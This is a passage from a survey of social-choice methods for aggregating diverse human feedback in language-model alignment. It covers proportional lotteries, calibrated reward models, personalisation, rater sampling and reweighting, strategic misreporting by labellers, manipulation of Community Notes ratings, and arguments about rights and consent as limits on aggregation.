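| Maximal lottery | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.560 |
| Random dictatorship | 56% | 14% | 30% | 0.62 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.497 |
| Kim and colleagues | 43% | 34% | 23% | 0.57 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.501 |

Kim and colleagues prove that the rule satisfies unanimity and monotonicity (moving a response up someone's ranking never lowers its probability), along with two axioms of their own:

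- Population-proportional alignment: each response gets at least a fraction α of the share of people who rank it first. The fraction can depend on the population, but must be above zero.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group that misreports its preferences can't raise its favourite's probability above a limit that grows with the group's size. For this rule, the limit for a group with share w is (1 + w)/2.

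In the running example, α is 1/1.30, so every community's favourite gets at least 77% of its proportional share. With two responses, the match is perfect. But with many responses and close contests, the bounds can add up to far more than 1. No method based on pooled comparisons can guarantee an α above 2/M for every population, where M is the number of responses, so the limit for 20 responses is 10%.

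No policy can be both proportional and Condorcet consistent, because proportionality requires giving a minority's favourite some probability and Condorcet consistency forbids it. Kim and colleagues let the developer choose a compromise by multiplying each u(y) by exp(κ · u(y)) before dividing by the total. At κ = 0, the policy is the proportional one. At κ = 10, the policy in the running example chooses P 78% of the time, M 19% and Q 3%. As κ grows further, the policy approaches always choosing the Condorcet winner.

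The rule was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, and then used to fine-tune Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter language model. One of the three language-model tasks used invented preferences over ten colours. In the other two, GPT-4.1 simulated groups of users who wanted different levels of expertise or different styles. The table compares the proportional version (κ = 0) with standard training, which was DPO for the language model. Win rates are against a random choice of film in the film test and against the original model in the language-model tasks.

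| Task | Win rate, proportional | Win rate, standard | α, proportional | α, standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films | 59.9% | 77.8% | 0.487 | 0 |
| Colours | 61.6% | 85.7% | 0.088 | 0.000 |
| Expertise | 76.1% | 77.0% | 0.143 | 0.132 |
| Style | 84.0% | 84.8% | 0.501 | 0.379 |

NLHF did no better than standard training on films, with a win rate of 77.1% and an α of 0. A policy that serves minorities has to write responses that most people would vote against, so the proportional policy's lower win rates aren't a defect in themselves. The language models' proportionality is less impressive, since the worst-served group's favourite got under 9% of its share in the colour task, and the gain over standard training was tiny in the expertise task. GPT-4.1 classified the responses in the last two tasks, so some of the differences could be classification errors.

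A deeper weakness is that the axiom depends only on first choices. Suppose M were worth 0.9 to communities A and B instead of 0.4 and 0.5. No ranking changes, so the policy still writes M only 34% of the time and gives the three communities utilities of 0.74, 0.54 and 0.45. Always writing M would give them 0.9, 0.9 and 1, which is better for every community. A developer could find this policy by maximising the product of utilities, but only if they knew the utilities.

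### Several reward models that match the population

Another way to keep minorities in the target is to represent them with separate reward models. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), which Halpern and colleagues summarise in their survey, fits a small set of reward models with weights λ₁, λ₂ and so on that add up to 1. The set is calibrated if, for every pair of responses, the total weight of the reward models that score y above z equals the share of people who prefer y to z:

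Σ λⱼ · [rⱼ(y) > rⱼ(z)] = w(y, z)

where the bracket is 1 if the statement is true and 0 otherwise. No single reward model can do this when people disagree, since it always ranks one of the two responses higher. Three can do it in the running example, one for each community's ranking, with weights of 56%, 30% and 14%.

The developer doesn't have to sort annotators into groups beforehand, and so doesn't have to decide which differences between them matter. Each reward model gives a consistent ranking, so the developer can use each one to train a separate policy and then choose between the policies at random according to the weights. This preserves whole points of view, whereas a proportional lottery preserves only the probability of each response. A user who stayed with one policy would get consistent answers across prompts.

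But calibration doesn't recover the actual communities. The four rankings in the alternative population above match the same percentages equally well, and a set built from them would write M 44% of the time instead of 14%. Keeping each annotator's answers together would help distinguish such populations, as it does for welfare measures.

### Different answers by chance

Under all these lotteries, two people who ask the same question can get opposing answers purely by chance. This is hard to justify when a person relies on the answer. For example, someone who asks whether to report a colleague's misconduct is not helped much by the fact that other people got different advice.

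The usual reply is that some arbitrariness is unavoidable. In a cycle, a fixed choice is just as arbitrary, and it disappoints the same people every time. Language models already vary their answers, so a lottery would only make the odds deliberate. Over many prompts, each community would get its favourite about as often as the lottery intends. If community B's favourite has a 30% chance on each of 1,000 independent prompts, B will almost certainly get it between 26% and 34% of the time. This reply works well for requests such as names, stories or jokes. Halpern and colleagues note that sampling from several policies counters the tendency to repeat a few high-scoring responses, which is valuable in creative work. The reply works less well for a question that someone asks once.

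Users can also undo the lottery by asking again until they get the answer they want. Under the proportional policy for the running example, a member of B who asks three times has a 54% chance of seeing Q at least once. A developer can accidentally undo the lottery by setting the model to favour its most likely output, which would raise the probability of b in the cycle from 60% to nearly 100%.

Proportional targets work poorly for factual questions. If 10% of the population believes a false claim about a vaccine, a strictly proportional policy would repeat the claim 10% of the time. Giving each side its share makes sense for disputes about values, but someone then has to decide which disputes are about values.

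### Showing several answers

Halpern and colleagues describe alternatives that use the same set of reward models without leaving the result to chance. One is to show several answers together, so a user in the running example would see P, M and Q. Each user sees her favourite and learns that other people disagree with it.

Seeing a response in a list is different from receiving it alone, though. The strict community in the earlier example objected to certain people getting frank answers at all, so a list that includes frank answers doesn't meet its objection. Lists are also impractical when the model has to act, for instance by sending an email or approving a request. Someone still has to decide which views are common enough to include and which to list first.

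### Personalising answers

The other alternative is to give each user the response that suits her. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, show how much this can raise average utility. If half of all users assign a utility of 1 to the first of two responses and 0 to the second, and the other half assign the reverse, every lottery with the same probabilities for all users has an average utility of 0.5. A policy that chooses the response according to which half the user belongs to achieves 1. In the running example, A would get P, B would get Q and C would get M.

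If groups don't overlap, a developer can run NLHF on each. Real users belong to several groups at once, for example by age, country and religion, and training separately for every combination of K groups could require up to 2^K policies, most with very little data. The method of Brodkey and colleagues keeps one lottery for each group and combines those of the groups that a user belongs to. They prove that, with enough comparisons, the resulting policy achieves the distortion D within every listed group. If nearly all of a group's members share a favourite response, the distortion within that group approaches 1.

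The number of comparisons needed grows logarithmically with the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the smallest group's share of the population. Drawing one response in each pair from the current policy and the other at random reduces a factor in the bound from m(m − 1)/2 to m − 1, where m is the number of responses. For ten responses, this factor falls from 45 to 9.

In an experiment with people's ratings of four coffees, the method had an average distortion of 1.08 in the worst-served group, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The worst-served group therefore got about 93% of the best average utility that a single lottery could have given it, compared with 78% under NLHF. A second experiment used a language model's ratings of six answers to one question. Both experiments involve a short, fixed list of options, so they test how the method combines groups but not the training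 of a chatbot.

The method requires information about each user's groups, both in training and whenever she asks a question. Brodkey and colleagues suggest that account settings, custom instructions and saved memory could supply this information. Other approaches, which Halpern and colleagues review, infer a user's preferences from a handful of her choices and describe them as a mixture of a few common reward functions. Either way, the system has to hold information that some users would rather not reveal, and that information can be wrong.

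Personalisation may be unwelcome even when the guess is perfect. Halpern and colleagues warn that it can narrow the information people see and reinforce their existing views, and they cite calls to limit it. If P misleads members of community A in a way they like, personalisation delivers P to exactly the people it misleads. A developer could personalise tone, detail and examples while keeping factual claims the same for everyone, but many disputes between communities are about content.

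## Who is counted, how groups are drawn, and manipulation

Every rule needs a sample of raters, and many also need a list of groups. Small changes in either can change the result. In the running example, M beats P under the Borda count by 0.57 to 0.56. If everyone's preferences stayed the same but community A supplied 58% of the annotators instead of 56%, and B supplied 28% instead of 30%, P would win with a score of 0.58.

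### Training on different groups' feedback

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (AAAI 2026) measured how much the choice of raters matters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, who each rated five responses to prompts about gender on five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness. The responses came from a language model without safety filtering, so some were offensive. About three people rated each response, and they disagreed in 85% of cases.

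| Comparison | Difference in ratings |
|---|---|
| Men and women | Men rated toxicity 18% lower and stereotypical bias 20.9% lower |
| Conservatives and liberals | Conservatives rated emotional awareness 27% higher and sensitivity 27.9% higher |
| Black and White participants | Black participants rated emotional awareness 44% higher and sensitivity 58% higher |

These figures come from an ordinal regression that controls for people's other characteristics. They probably describe the odds of giving a higher rating, so the average ratings differed by smaller percentages.

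The researchers then used DPO to train seven models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on equal amounts of feedback from contrasting groups. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' responses. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants'. The effects were small but held across the seven models. They don't show that one group gives better feedback, because every score reflects the standard of a single AI judge. A model trained on Black participants' ratings might do better by those participants' standards.

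A further experiment compared ways of handling disagreement about toxicity.

| What the developer trains on | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries information that majority labels discard. But averaging the ratings also hides who disagreed, and it worked about as well as keeping every rating. The benefit may come from letting a strong minority rating move the label. Training on yes-or-no ratings also worked less well (−0.198), which fits that explanation. Training on unanimous ratings may have done poorly simply because only about 15% of the responses were left to train on.

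### Who is in the sample

Developers often don't document who supplied their preference data. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) describes a dataset that links every rating to a profile of the person who gave it. The 1,500 English-speaking participants said what they wanted from an AI system, then talked to several language models and rated the responses. According to *PRISM-X* (2026), a later study that uses the data, participants joined from 75 countries through the recruitment site Prolific. The UK and US samples had 300 people each, matched to the census on age, gender and ethnicity.

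Those two countries have about 5% of the world's population but supplied at least 40% of the participants. The matching also covered only three traits, so the two national samples could still be unbalanced on religion or politics.

A developer who knows the right proportions can reweight the data. If community A makes up 56% of the population and 70% of the annotators, each comparison from A should count 0.8 times. If B makes up 30% of the population and 15% of the annotators, each comparison from B should count twice. Reweighting corrects only for traits the developer has recorded. In this example, it also doubles the influence of anything unusual about the few members of B who took part.

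*Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) used PRISM to audit nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. It measured how often each model ranked two responses in the same order as the participant who had rated them, and compared the groups with the highest and lowest agreement. The table gives the average gap across the nine models and the number of models with a significant difference between groups (p < 0.05).

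| Attribute | Average gap, percentage points | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 8 |
| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4 |
| Location | 5.9 | 8 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 9 |
| Education | 4.4 | 2 |
| Age | 3.7 | 8 |
| Employment | 3.7 | 8 |
| Marital status | 3.6 | 7 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 4 |

The size of a gap depends partly on how the researchers drew the groups. The gap between the best and worst of ten religious categories will usually exceed the gap between the best and worst of three gender categories, because there are more religious categories and the small ones have noisy averages. The evidence is strongest for religion, ethnicity and location, where the gaps are fairly large and the differences are significant for nearly every model. Religion has the largest gap, but it wasn't among the traits that PRISM matched to the census.

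In another test, GPT-4o answered controversial questions as a member of each group, and a reward model scored the answers. The average score was −6.33 for non-religious answers, −6.94 for Christian ones and −7.08 for Muslim ones. Li, Fang and colleagues attribute such gaps to having more annotators from some groups than others, which is plausible but untested. The gaps could also arise because GPT-4o wrote less convincing answers for some groups.

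One attempted repair was to train the reward models to give equal scores to answers written from different groups' perspectives. For a 3-billion-parameter model, this reduced the average gap in agreement from 5.5 to 3.1 percentage points. But the model's score on a test of difficult chat questions also fell from 84.9 to 73.9, and its safety score from 92.7 to 87.5. These are large losses, and equal scores are the wrong target if one of the answers is false.

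### Named groups, clusters and no groups

If a developer names the groups in advance, everyone can see whom the rule protects, and those groups can include a minority too small for an algorithm to find. But a demographic category may not be a community in the sense used here. Ali and colleagues measured agreement about toxicity within each group using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 for the political and ethnic groups. People in the same category disagreed a lot, so a category's average can hide people whom a response serves badly.

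Clustering groups people by their judgements, so it can find communities that no census records. But the clusters depend on the algorithm, the number of clusters and the questions people answered, as in the French election where the Polis method ranked François Bayrou 11th. Clusters are also hard to contest because people may not know they are in one.

Some methods, such as the mean split functions of Blair and colleagues and pairwise calibrated reward models, need no groups. They avoid disputes over group boundaries, but they can't guarantee a minimum to any particular community. With mean split functions, the choice of comments also matters in some of the ways that the choice of groups otherwise would.

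### Splitting a community

Group boundaries matter most under the minimum rule. Suppose N is a revised version of M, and a quarter of community A dislikes the revision. The table gives each group's average utility.

| Group | Share of the population | Utility of M | Utility of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, most members | 42% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| A, dissenting members | 14% | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| A as a whole | 56% | 0.4 | 0.5 |
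| B | 30% | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| C | 14% | 1 | 0.5 |

If A counts as one community, the minimum is 0.4 for M and 0.5 for N, so N wins. If the dissenters count as a separate community, N's minimum falls to 0.2 and M wins, even though the population and everyone's views are the same.

Splitting a group can never raise a response's lowest group average, because the original group's average lies between the averages of its parts. A faction that dislikes a response can therefore gain something close to a veto by winning recognition as a community. In the example, the dissenters would ask for recognition, most of A and all of B would oppose it, and C would support it because C prefers M. Each side therefore has a reason to argue for the group boundaries that favor the response it prefers.

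The minimum equals the population's average if everybody is in a single group, and it depends only on the worst-off individual if each person is a separate group. Even several groups can produce the average if they don't match the sides of the dispute. In the running example, if a developer groups people by region and every region has the same mix of A, B and C, the minimum picks P, just as the average does.

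Some other welfare functions are less sensitive to group boundaries. Averaging over people gives the same answer wherever the boundaries are. When A splits, the population-weighted product of utilities for N falls from 0.53 to 0.50, which is still above M's 0.49. An average that counts each group once is sensitive to boundaries, because a community that splits in two gets twice the weight.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

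Raters can also change the outcome by misreporting their preferences. In the running example, if members of A who make up 3% of the population falsely say they prefer Q to M, M's Borda score falls from 0.57 to 0.555 and their favourite, P, wins with 0.56.

The philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that this problem is general. Their theorem covers any rule that accepts every possible set of rankings, always picks one winner, and can pick any of at least three responses. Unless such a rule is a dictatorship, in which one person's favourite always wins, there is some situation where a voter can gain by misreporting her ranking.

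The theorem means that no better voting rule for feedback will remove every incentive to misreport. It doesn't establish how often raters could gain by misreporting, or how easily they could recognise those cases. A hired annotator who labels a few hundred responses has little influence on the model, little idea of how others will vote, and often little interest in the result. An organised community that knows which answer it wants is better placed to exploit the rule.

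The theorem has exceptions. Majority voting between two responses gives people no reason to lie about their preferences, but a model can write far more than two responses. Random dictatorship, which follows the preference of one randomly drawn person, gives no reason to lie either. But as Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) point out in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, economists have long found it unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone else. The remaining exception applies only when people's preferences are restricted, and it favours the median voter.

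### Exaggeration under the average and the median

Suppose five people say, from 0 to 10, how frank a model should be about medical risks. Their true ideals are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 8, and each person likes a setting less the further it is from their ideal. The fourth person, whose ideal is 7, considers three possible answers.

| Her report | Average | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 7, her true ideal | 5.0 | 5 |
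| 10 | 5.6 | 5 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 4 |

Exaggerating to 10 moves the average closer to her ideal but leaves the median at 5, because the median depends only on which side of it she is on. She can move the median by crossing to the other side, but this takes it further from her ideal.

The median is resistant to exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far people are from the middle, but this means it also doesn't reflect how much they care. When two communities want different settings and the members within each agree, the median is always the larger community's ideal.

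Feffer and colleagues studied this conflict in a proposal to combine people's views on how self-driving cars should behave in unavoidable accidents. Each person's weights on the features of an outcome form an arrow of length 1, and the proposal averages the arrows. A wider angle between two communities' arrows means that they disagree about more pairs of outcomes. In the simplest case, the minority's share of the disputes it wins is

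(angle between the average and the majority's arrow) / (angle between the two communities' arrows)

Averaging gives a 30% minority less than a proportional share of the disputes, and the shortfall grows as the conflict between the communities increases. The minority wins 28% of the disputes when the angle between the communities is 60 degrees, 26% at 90 degrees and only 13% at 150 degrees.

Misreporting makes this worse. At 90 degrees, the majority can report a weight of 0.90 on what it cares about and −0.43 on what the minority cares about. The negative weight cancels the minority's influence, so the average points in the majority's true direction. Feffer and colleagues prove that the majority wins every dispute whenever the reports reach an equilibrium without randomisation. Taking the median of each weight removes the incentive to lie, but the majority then wins every dispute even when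 everyone is honest.

### Strategyproof RLHF and its cost

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) prove in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for training language models on feedback from conflicting labellers, including MaxMin-RLHF, can reward labellers for misreporting their preferences.

In one of their examples, two labellers judge two responses. The first labeller cares only about feature 1 and the second only about feature 2. The first response has half a unit of each feature, and the second has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. If both labellers are honest, the first response has the higher total utility, 1 to 0.75. But if the first labeller pretends to dislike feature 2 as much as she likes feature 1, the first response's reported total falls to 0.5 and the second response wins with 0.75. Her utility rises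 from 0.5 to 0.75, while the other labeller's falls from 0.5 to zero.

A single labeller can do much more damage than this. In the worst case, she can reduce average welfare from near its maximum to almost nothing by overstating her view of a feature that nobody cares about.

Full protection against manipulation can also greatly reduce welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem to prove that, with k labellers, no strategyproof method can guarantee more than 1/k of the best achievable average welfare. For example, suppose each of 100 labellers has a favourite response worth 1 to her and 0 to everyone else, and a compromise is worth 0.9 to all of them. A method that always follows one person's favourite produces an average utility of 0.01. The other kind of strategyproof method holds a vote between two responses fixed in advance, which fails when both are worthless.

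The paper's own method protects slightly less against manipulation and requires stronger assumptions. It fits a separate set of reward weights to each labeller's comparisons, with a margin of error, and takes the median of each weight across labellers. It then chooses the policy that does best in the worst case within those margins. The key assumption is that the policy can raise or lower each feature independently of the others. Under that assumption and with unlimited data, the method amounts to a majority vote on every feature, so no labeller has a reason to lie.

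With limited data, the most a labeller can gain by misreporting shrinks roughly in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of comparisons from each labeller. The loss in average welfare is at most about

√(d/k) + k · √(d/n)

up to constants and logarithmic factors, and provided that the comparisons cover the relevant features well. Adding labellers shrinks the first term but enlarges the second. If the number of labellers doubles, each must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same. Participants in the study by Ali and colleagues rated only five responses each, far too few to fit separate weights for every person.

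The first term also relies on the median approaching the average as more labellers join, which may not happen when communities differ in size and in how strongly they feel. Suppose 56% of people give formality a weight of −0.1 and 44% give it a weight of 1. The average weight is 0.38, so formal responses produce more welfare, but the median stays at −0.1 however many people take part. In this case, using the median protects against lying at the minority's expense.

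A developer could instead measure how manipulable a rule is and tolerate a little manipulation. In auction design, researchers train neural networks to have low "regret", which is the most a participant could gain by misreporting. An and Du warn that a weak search for profitable misreports can underestimate regret and make a manipulable rule look safe.

### Coordinated rating on Community Notes

Community Notes faces this problem in practice, because anyone who joins can rate notes on posts they want to protect. The bridging score offers some defence, since approval from only one side adds little to a note's score. It offers less defence against a group that wants to block a note. In the earlier example, a note that five raters from each side all found helpful scored 0.49. If one of the ten rates it unhelpful in order to block it, the score drops to 0.39, just below X's threshold of 0.40.

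X therefore also filters raters, removing a person's ratings from the calculation if fewer than two thirds of them match the status the notes eventually received. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested this filter in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*. They ran X's published code from June 2025 on simulated ratings of 20,000 notes by 10,750 raters, because in real data nobody can be sure which raters are honest.

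The simulated attackers rated normally except when a note deserved publication, and then they usually marked it down. When about 12% of raters did this every time, no helpful notes appeared. In a more selective attack, a coordinated group marked down only notes that leaned to one side. When the group made up about 20% of raters, it blocked all the helpful notes on that side without affecting the other side's. If honest raters were polarised or rated mostly one side's notes, a group as small as 5% of raters could be enough to block 90% of the targeted notes.

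The filter compared each rater's ratings with the consensus, and it caught most attackers while they were rare. Once they made up about 12% of raters, their votes changed the final status of so many notes that their ratings matched it, and the filter stopped detecting them. Any test of this kind can't protect the consensus from a group large enough to shift it.

These are simulations, so they don't show how often anyone has manipulated X in this way. Even without attackers, the code left roughly 30–40% of helpful notes unpublished. The simulated attackers were scattered at random across notes, whereas a real group could direct its members to a few chosen posts and so might need a much smaller share of all raters. The attacks hardly changed how many unhelpful notes got published, but the attackers only marked good notes down, so this is weak evidence about a campaign to promote false ones.

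Truong and colleagues suggest looking for sudden drops in publication. In their simulation, the share of targeted notes that were published fell from about 20% to 1%, which an auditor could notice. But the auditor would need to know which side each note leaned towards, and the algorithm's estimates of this also became less accurate under attack. The researchers therefore recommend an outside check on the notes' leanings and encouraging volunteers to rate notes from both sides.

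A successful campaign would do more lasting damage if a developer used the ratings for RLCF. The reward model would learn to give low scores to accurate notes of a certain kind, and the trained policy would write fewer of them, even on posts the group had never seen.

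## Whether aggregated preferences should set the target

Defences against manipulation can make feedback more honest, but honest preferences may still be the wrong thing to train on. A majority can sincerely want a model to treat a minority badly, and a compromise can win wide approval by saying very little. Some researchers want better rules for combining preferences, while others want developers to train on something else.

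### Three proposals for the target

Every training method has to combine conflicting answers. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues therefore conclude in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should openly choose the rule for combining them, with the help of social choice theory, instead of accepting whatever rule the loss function implies. They expect the result to be fairer, more accurate on factual questions and more widely accepted.

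"Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback" proposes reinforcement learning from collective human feedback, which adds an explicit aggregation step to training. In one version, a jury ranks the responses to each prompt, a voting rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the combined ranking. In another, a model learns to predict how people with different characteristics would rate a response. The developer then simulates ratings for a representative sample of the population and combines them with a welfare function. In both versions, the developer could publish the rule used to combine people's preferences.

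*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) argues that preferences are the wrong target, however well a developer combines them. People construct their preferences from reasons and values, and a ranking of options leaves these out. Some of those values may have no common scale, and rational choice theory doesn't determine which preferences are morally acceptable. The paper proposes that each AI system follow standards that suit its role, such as that of a general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the system has negotiated.

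Training AI systems to a role standard would change the question that annotators answer. "Which response do you prefer?" mixes every consideration together. Under a role standard, annotators would make specific judgements, such as whether a medical assistant has revealed something private or hidden a serious risk. Developers would also train different systems to different standards, since a tutor and a legal adviser owe people different things.

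Developers who use norms still have to resolve disagreement, because general principles rarely settle how they apply to a particular case. Razeghi (2026) points this out in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, citing evidence that in much preference data the stated principles conflict or favour neither response. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that annotators decide such cases with too much freedom and too little scrutiny, which can create a false impression of ethical compliance. If two annotators read "be respectful" differently, the developer needs a rule for combining their judgements. Even so, a norm helps because both annotators are answering the same question and can give reasons for their answers.

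A third proposal starts from the need to justify a system's behaviour to the people it affects. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that the main task is to find fair principles that people with different moral beliefs would endorse on reflection, rather than the true moral principles. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, develop this into an account of alignment as the fair treatment of claims. They object that targets such as "helpful, honest and harmless" give too little guidance when a system affects several parties, and too little weight to justifying its behaviour to them. Their target is whatever principles a fair process produces, so a developer would run the process first and then train on the results, much as in *Collective Constitutional AI*.

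A claim here is something that others owe a person, so it is narrower than a preference. *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims* draws on the philosopher John Broome to argue that fairness means respecting claims in proportion to their strength. In the earlier example about university admissions, a student who needs to know about the Pell Grant has a strong claim to the information, while customers who find it tedious have a weak claim to be spared it. Someone still has to judge how strong each claim is, and people's preferences can help. *Justice After Identity* (2026) treats preferences this way, as evidence but not as the final standard.

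The preferences a developer collects depend partly on how it asks for them. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, ran five studies with a total of 2,508 participants. Participants who selected principles for an AI system without knowing what position they would hold prioritised the worst-off more often than those who knew their position, and were more likely to endorse such principles on reflection. Greater concern for fairness explained the difference, rather than politics or attitudes to risk. The studies don't prove that choosing without this knowledge leads to the right principles.

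### Preferences about other people's lives

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot to help plan her wedding to a man of another faith. People in her position make up 10% of the population, and each would lose 1 unit of utility if the model refused such requests. Another 54% disapprove of these marriages and would each lose 0.2 units if it helped. The remaining 36% don't care. Most people want the model to refuse, and refusing also has the higher average utility, because it lowers the average by 0.10, while helping lowers it by 0.54 × 0.2 = 0.108. If the developer ignores preferences about other people's marriages, helping has the higher average utility, because only the 0.10 loss from refusing still counts.

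The philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known argument for ignoring people's preferences about what others should get. If a rule counts these preferences along with what people want for themselves, how well someone fares depends on how highly others regard them. This undermines the equal treatment that made aggregation attractive. John Harsanyi, whose theorem supports averaging utilities, also thought the average should exclude malice, envy and similar motives.

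The best reply is that many admirable preferences are about others. Wealthy customers who want poorer students to hear about the Pell Grant have such preferences, as do people who object to cruelty to animals. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that young children and animals may need dedicated representatives, who would vote only on others' behalf. A rule that ignored every preference of this kind would also ignore those representatives' votes.

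Excluding only prejudiced preferences is difficult because a comparison doesn't record the annotator's motive. An annotator might reject an answer because she dislikes the people it helps or because she thinks it is false. Sorting annotators by motive also gives the developer an excuse to discard inconvenient feedback. Conitzer and colleagues raise the same concern about attempts to correct people's psychological biases.

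They also describe a design that could help, in which annotators justify each ranking by choosing from a fixed list of principles and the model learns to score responses on each principle separately. If nothing on the list supports refusing to help the couple, the objection cannot directly affect the reward. Annotators could still cite an acceptable principle as a pretext, and whoever writes the list has a great deal of power.

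Limiting what a rule may decide seems more workable than judging the reasons behind each vote. The couple could then get help whatever others think of their marriage. However, Sen's paradox shows that giving people authority over their own affairs can conflict with unanimous preferences.

### Whether wide approval shows truth or fairness

The argument for counting votes is strong on factual questions. If 101 people judge a claim independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Conitzer and colleagues cite research on voting about facts and add that a diverse group is less likely to miss something important.

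Members of a community often make the same mistakes, so their judgements aren't independent, which is an argument for bridging. Suppose half of all notes are accurate, and each of two communities approves 80% of accurate notes and 30% of inaccurate ones. A note that one community approves has a 73% chance of being accurate. If both approve it, the chance rises to 88% if the communities make their mistakes independently, but stays at 73% if they make exactly the same mistakes.

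Approval is evidence that an answer is right only if people would have been less likely to approve a wrong one. A response saying that an issue is complicated and that both sides have good points might get 90% approval whichever side is right. A developer could test for this by showing some raters a response that makes the opposite claim. If that response is approved just as often, raters are probably reacting to tone. Widely approved responses aren't always bland, though, since some notes on X have won wide approval while directly contradicting a post.

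Developers can check raters' judgements of fact against later evidence, but have no comparable check on judgements of value. *Against Coercion* (2026) points out that even moral philosophers, psychologists and legal scholars don't agree on a list of values. Schuster and Kilov (2025) argue in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* that crowdsourcing, RLHF and training on written principles all fail to give enough reason to believe that a model's answer to a moral controversy is right. They also argue that these methods don't make the answer politically legitimate.

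Wide approval can still be evidence of fairness. If people on every side accept a response, it probably doesn't sacrifice any side's interests. But this inference depends on who the raters are. Two political parties might both approve of a policy that harms prisoners, who have no vote on it, and people who are used to poor treatment may accept too little. *Justice After Identity* adds that models can give safe, abstract answers that avoid deciding whose interests must give way. Such an answer may offend nobody and still leave the weaker side's treatment unchanged.

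### Rights as limits on a rule

Any rule that adds up gains and losses can let many small gains outweigh one person's serious loss. Rights are meant to prevent this. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, which applies John Rawls's theory of justice to AI, first requires that a system not threaten anyone's basic liberties. In an essay for the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, Gabriel argues that AI systems to which norms of justice apply must support citizens' rights and pay particular attention to the worst-off.

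Training can treat a right as a penalty on responses that violate it or as a limit that excludes them. Subtracting k from the reward of a forbidden response multiplies its probability, relative to other responses, by e^(−k/β). With k at 0.5 and β at 0.1, the response becomes about 150 times less likely. But if enough people like the response to raise its reward by 0.5, their support cancels the penalty, so the right counts only as another preference to be weighed. A limit removes the response before the voting rule applies. Limits matter even more for proportional lotteries, which would otherwise give a response that violates someone's rights a share of the output.

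The main objection to exempting rights from aggregation is that rights also need interpretation. Privacy can conflict with free expression, and a developer who settles that conflict in a filter has made a political decision out of public view. A long list of rights would also leave few questions to aggregation. These are good reasons to keep the list short, but they don't justify letting a majority decide everything.

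It is harder to decide who writes the list. If the public votes on it, the majority sets its own limits. If experts write it, people may reasonably ask why the experts' disputed values should bind them. If the company writes it, users have no vote. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, conclude that experts alone or public participation alone may not be enough, and suggest combining the two.

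Existing law is a reasonable place to start, because courts can interpret it and legislatures can change it without the developer's permission. But it is a poor guide where it denies people basic liberties, and a model that serves many countries will be subject to conflicting laws.

### Collective consent

The people affected could also set some of the limits themselves. Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?*, ask each person how much she values each response and which ones she finds acceptable. Their rule returns every response that society consents to, which could be all of them or none, and leaves the final choice to some later procedure. It can withhold consent for three reasons:

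- Insufficient support: too few people accept the response.
- Harm to a minority: the response comes at a disproportionate cost to some group.
- A decisively better alternative: everyone accepts some other response, but not this one.

The "disapproval veto core" is meant to protect minorities by giving each group a veto that grows with its size. A group with a share s of the population can block a response if all its members find it unacceptable and all rank more than a fraction 1 − s of the candidates above it. A small group can therefore block only the responses it likes least. However, the rule can let through a response that most people reject.

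Their preferred version, the Approval-Weighted Veto Core, compares the objectors with the people who accept the response. A group S whose members all find response y unacceptable can block it if

(number of people in S) / (number who accept y) > 1 − (share of candidates that everyone in S ranks above y)

A group that makes up more than half the population can always block a response it finds unacceptable. A smaller group with share s of the population can always block a fraction s/(1 − s) of the candidate responses, which is about 11% for a group with 10% of the population and 43% for one with 30%.

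The table shows which responses would receive consent in the running example.

| Rule | People accept a utility of 0.4 or more | People accept a utility of 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| A majority accepts the response | P and M | P |
| Disapproval veto core | M | M |
| Approval-Weighted Veto Core | M | None |

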